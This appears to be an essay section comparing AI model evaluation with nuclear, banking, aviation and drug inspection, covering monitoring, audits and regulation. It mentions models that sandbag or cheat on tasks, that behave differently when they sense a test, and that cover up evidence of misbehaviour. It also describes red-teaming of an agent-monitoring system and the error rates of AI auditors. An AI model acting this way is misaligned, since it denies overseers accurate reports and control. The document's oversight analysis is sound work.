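Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to defend about whether its models try to undermine human control:

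1. Training didn't reward such behaviour.
2. Thorough tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted it during internal use.
4. The developer would detect reasoning about it.

Testers can examine the second claim by questioning a finished model. For the others, they need training records, logs, and a chance to test the company's monitoring.

This is a good objection to treating AI like a medical device that an inspector certifies once before sale, but a much weaker one to borrowing from nuclear inspection or bank supervision, which cover what happens inside a working organisation. Even the FDA gets involved before the first human trials, long before a drug goes on sale.

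### Inspections go out of date in weeks

A financial auditor has the advantage of examining a year that has already ended, and a small American bank in good condition can go 18 months between full examinations. An AI developer can release a new model before a review of its earlier ones is published. Anthropic's August report described its models as of 15 July, and METR's review of the misalignment section appeared on 20 October, 14 weeks later. By then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5, and METR had published a summary of its evaluation of another new model, Opus 5.5.

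Testing AI is becoming harder and more urgent. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities models need for AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. A model can also become more dangerous without a change to its weights, for example if the developer connects it to a new tool. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has suggested repeating tests after significant changes of this kind, and when outsiders find better ways to use a model.

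Evaluators can't repeat every test for each new model. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Aviation regulators save time by concentrating on the parts of a design that have changed, though this approach failed badly with MCAS. The approach is even riskier with an AI model, because training it to do one thing better can change how it behaves elsewhere.

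A permanent team can keep up with new models better than visiting inspectors can, and it can also examine things that change more slowly. Bank supervisors can't review every trade, so they spend much of their time on how the bank controls its risks. Evaluators could check whether a developer's monitoring covers every internal use and whether anybody responds to its warnings. These checks would still be useful when the next model arrives, though the failures at JPMorgan and Silicon Valley Bank suggest that they aren't enough on their own.

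### A copied model can't be recalled

If thieves copy a model's weights, the developer can't recall them the way a drug company can recall a bad batch of pills. The thieves can run the model on their own computers without its safety filters. Stolen weights are also ready to use, whereas a spy who copies the design of a centrifuge still has to build one.

Developers have good reason to worry about who gets access. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key it used for public models and had later probed its public systems. METR believes they got nothing sensitive. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator given a version of a model that doesn't refuse requests could also misuse it, for instance to help with a cyberattack. Tests can also cause harm by accident, as in the four Claude incidents, which all happened during tests built by the same outside partner.

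Evaluators can usually work on the developer's servers, though. Charnock and colleagues list precautions from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically, records of who opened which file, and supervised reading rooms. A few evaluators working under these rules probably add little to the risk from the developer's own, much larger staff.

Working on the developer's servers can expose the evaluators' own secrets. A developer that sees the test questions could train its model to pass. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that any solution has to protect both sides, much like the devices for checking warheads. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) discuss technical safeguards that could do this.

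### The developer has the experts and the computers

After the Hugging Face incident, METR had about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had done, many of them millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long. The agents had also left about 1.2 million fragments of files on a message board. METR needed AI to read all this. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR began with a limit of 40 million tokens a minute and repeatedly asked OpenAI for more, until the limit reached 400 million. The analysis cost roughly $400,000.

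METR therefore depended on the company it was investigating for the means to investigate it. METR also used an OpenAI model to do some of the reading, and found that the model often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing.

Money would help with this. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, which would pay for about 177 analyses of that size if METR spent none of it on salaries or other bills. Qualified people may be scarcer than money. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team to check all of the work. *The situation we are in* quotes a statement that METR and similar organisations feel "woefully under-resourced" compared with the pace of AI development.

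Chiodo's rule seems too strict for many useful inspections. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. They found several new weaknesses. A single METR employee had done the same at Anthropic earlier in the year.

Outsiders can also know things that a developer's staff don't. Apollo Research concedes that it will never know a training run as well as the people who ran it, but argues that finding deceptive models requires different skills from building good ones. A specialist group could develop those skills by working with several developers, if they give it access. Anthropic says it wants to close the gap between how well evaluators and its own staff understand its systems.

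### No licence to withdraw

The FAA can withhold a certificate, and the NRC can shut down a reactor. An American developer doesn't need a federal licence to release a frontier model, so the government has no licence to revoke if the developer obstructs an evaluator. In the EU, by contrast, Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

Congress could create a licence, but courts might not allow inspections without a warrant, because AI isn't among the few industries that the Supreme Court has recognised as closely regulated. The government could argue that frontier AI is dangerous enough to qualify despite its short history of regulation. A developer could reply that it writes software and that few special rules apply to it yet. It's unclear how the Court would decide.

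This uncertainty matters less than it might seem, because courts issue administrative warrants readily and Congress could let developers challenge a demand for records before they face a penalty. The main danger is that somebody deletes the records before inspectors see them, so the law would also need to require developers to preserve them. California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

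The small number of frontier developers is harder to change by law. If a regulator stops one of them from selling its models, many customers suffer and the remaining companies gain power. The FDA has this problem with factories that make scarce medicines, and the FAA limited Boeing's production of the MAX instead of stopping it. Having so few developers also makes it difficult to learn which rules work. Researchers could divide 473 factories in Gujarat into two groups, but they can't run a useful trial with five or six AI companies. However, a government could afford to put permanent inspectors in all of them.

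### Rival states

US government inspectors can't enter laboratories in China. If inspections slow American developers down or leak their secrets, Chinese developers may catch up without accepting any inspection themselves. Governments could use this argument against almost any safety rule, so the length of the delay matters. Evaluators who work alongside staff during development should cause much less delay than a long review at the end.

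Rival governments have sometimes accepted inspections. China allowed them at its audit firms because it wanted access to American investors. Iran allowed them at its nuclear sites but withdrew much of its cooperation when relations got worse. A government that sees its best AI model as a weapon may refuse to let inspectors examine it, whatever it is offered in return.

Cotra thinks safety standards will probably have to apply internationally in the end. Inspectors would then need something they can count. Nuclear inspectors count plutonium, and AI inspectors might count computer chips, but a country can use the same chips for a dangerous model or for a weather forecast.

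### Where AI is easier to inspect

Factory inspectors see a few days of work and have to guess about the rest, but an AI developer can keep a record of nearly everything its models write. Anthropic found the first three Claude incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, then widened the search to roughly 481 million. A simple scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but nothing else as serious.

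The first search missed the fourth incident because it overlooked a set of transcripts. Anthropic noticed them in August while gathering material for METR, so preparing for an outside review helped even before the review began. The case also shows that a search can miss incidents in a complete log if it doesn't cover all of it.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a database that accounts for all of an AI company's computing and what it was for, much as the IAEA accounts for uranium. They think their basic method wouldn't withstand determined cheating, but that extra checks could keep the error to about 6%. For a company with a million identical chips, that would be like losing track of 60,000, which may be enough to hide some important research.

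Another advantage of evaluating AI is that a model can be copied exactly. No two hospitals are the same, so the Danish trial of surprise inspections needed 23 hospitals and still gave an imprecise result. Transluce could give the same model the same task thousands of times and change only who seemed to be asking. Two evaluators can also test identical copies separately and compare results without interrupting the developer's business. Charnock and colleagues note that this works only if the developer keeps the old version available after releasing a new one.

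AI can also read far more than any team of inspectors. Hall and Thompson tested AI auditors on transcripts that people had already labelled. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the best auditors caught nearly all cases of cheating on tasks and about 80% of cases of sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do.

That sounds good, but serious misbehaviour may be rare. Suppose that 1,000 transcripts out of a million contain sandbagging. The auditor would catch 800 of them and raise

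0.05 × 999,000 = 49,950

false alarms, so people would have to read about 63 flagged transcripts to find each real case. Hall and Thompson therefore think the tools are better for estimating how common a problem is than for catching every instance. If a share *f* of all transcripts gets flagged, the true rate is

(*f* − 0.05) / 0.75.

If an auditor flags 8% of transcripts, the formula gives an estimated true rate of 4%. But the estimate is unreliable for rare problems. If the false alarm rate were really 5.1% instead of the assumed 5%, the formula would give a rate of 0.13% even if there were no sandbagging, which is more than the 0.1% in the example.

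The records may also become unreliable. METR warned in October that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and wants developers to protect their logging tools as carefully as other critical security systems. Seals and cameras at nuclear plants need the same kind of protection, but the material they monitor cannot tamper with them.

### Which differences could go away?

Some of these differences would largely disappear if legislators acted, while others depend on discoveries that nobody can schedule. This is a rough ranking, from the easiest to remove to the hardest:

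| Difference | What could remove it | What would probably remain |
|---|---|---|
| No licence, and doubt about warrants | Law | Few developers, so harsh penalties hurt customers |
| Danger before release | Law that covers training and internal use | Disputes about when inspection should start |
| Developers' experts and computers | Money | A shortage of qualified people |
| Models that change within weeks | Money for permanent teams | Less time for each model |
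| Weights that nobody can recall | Research on secure access, and money | The damage if a theft succeeds |
| No agreed standard | Research first, then law | Disagreement about how much risk to accept |
| Evaluation awareness | Research | Possibly most of the problem |
| Rival states | Agreements between governments | Suspicion of secret work |

Evaluation awareness ranks near the bottom because more access doesn't solve it. Even if a developer gave evaluators full access and answered every question honestly, the evaluators might still not know how the model behaves when it doesn't expect a test. Rivalry between states ranks last because no country can remove it by changing its own laws or spending more on research.
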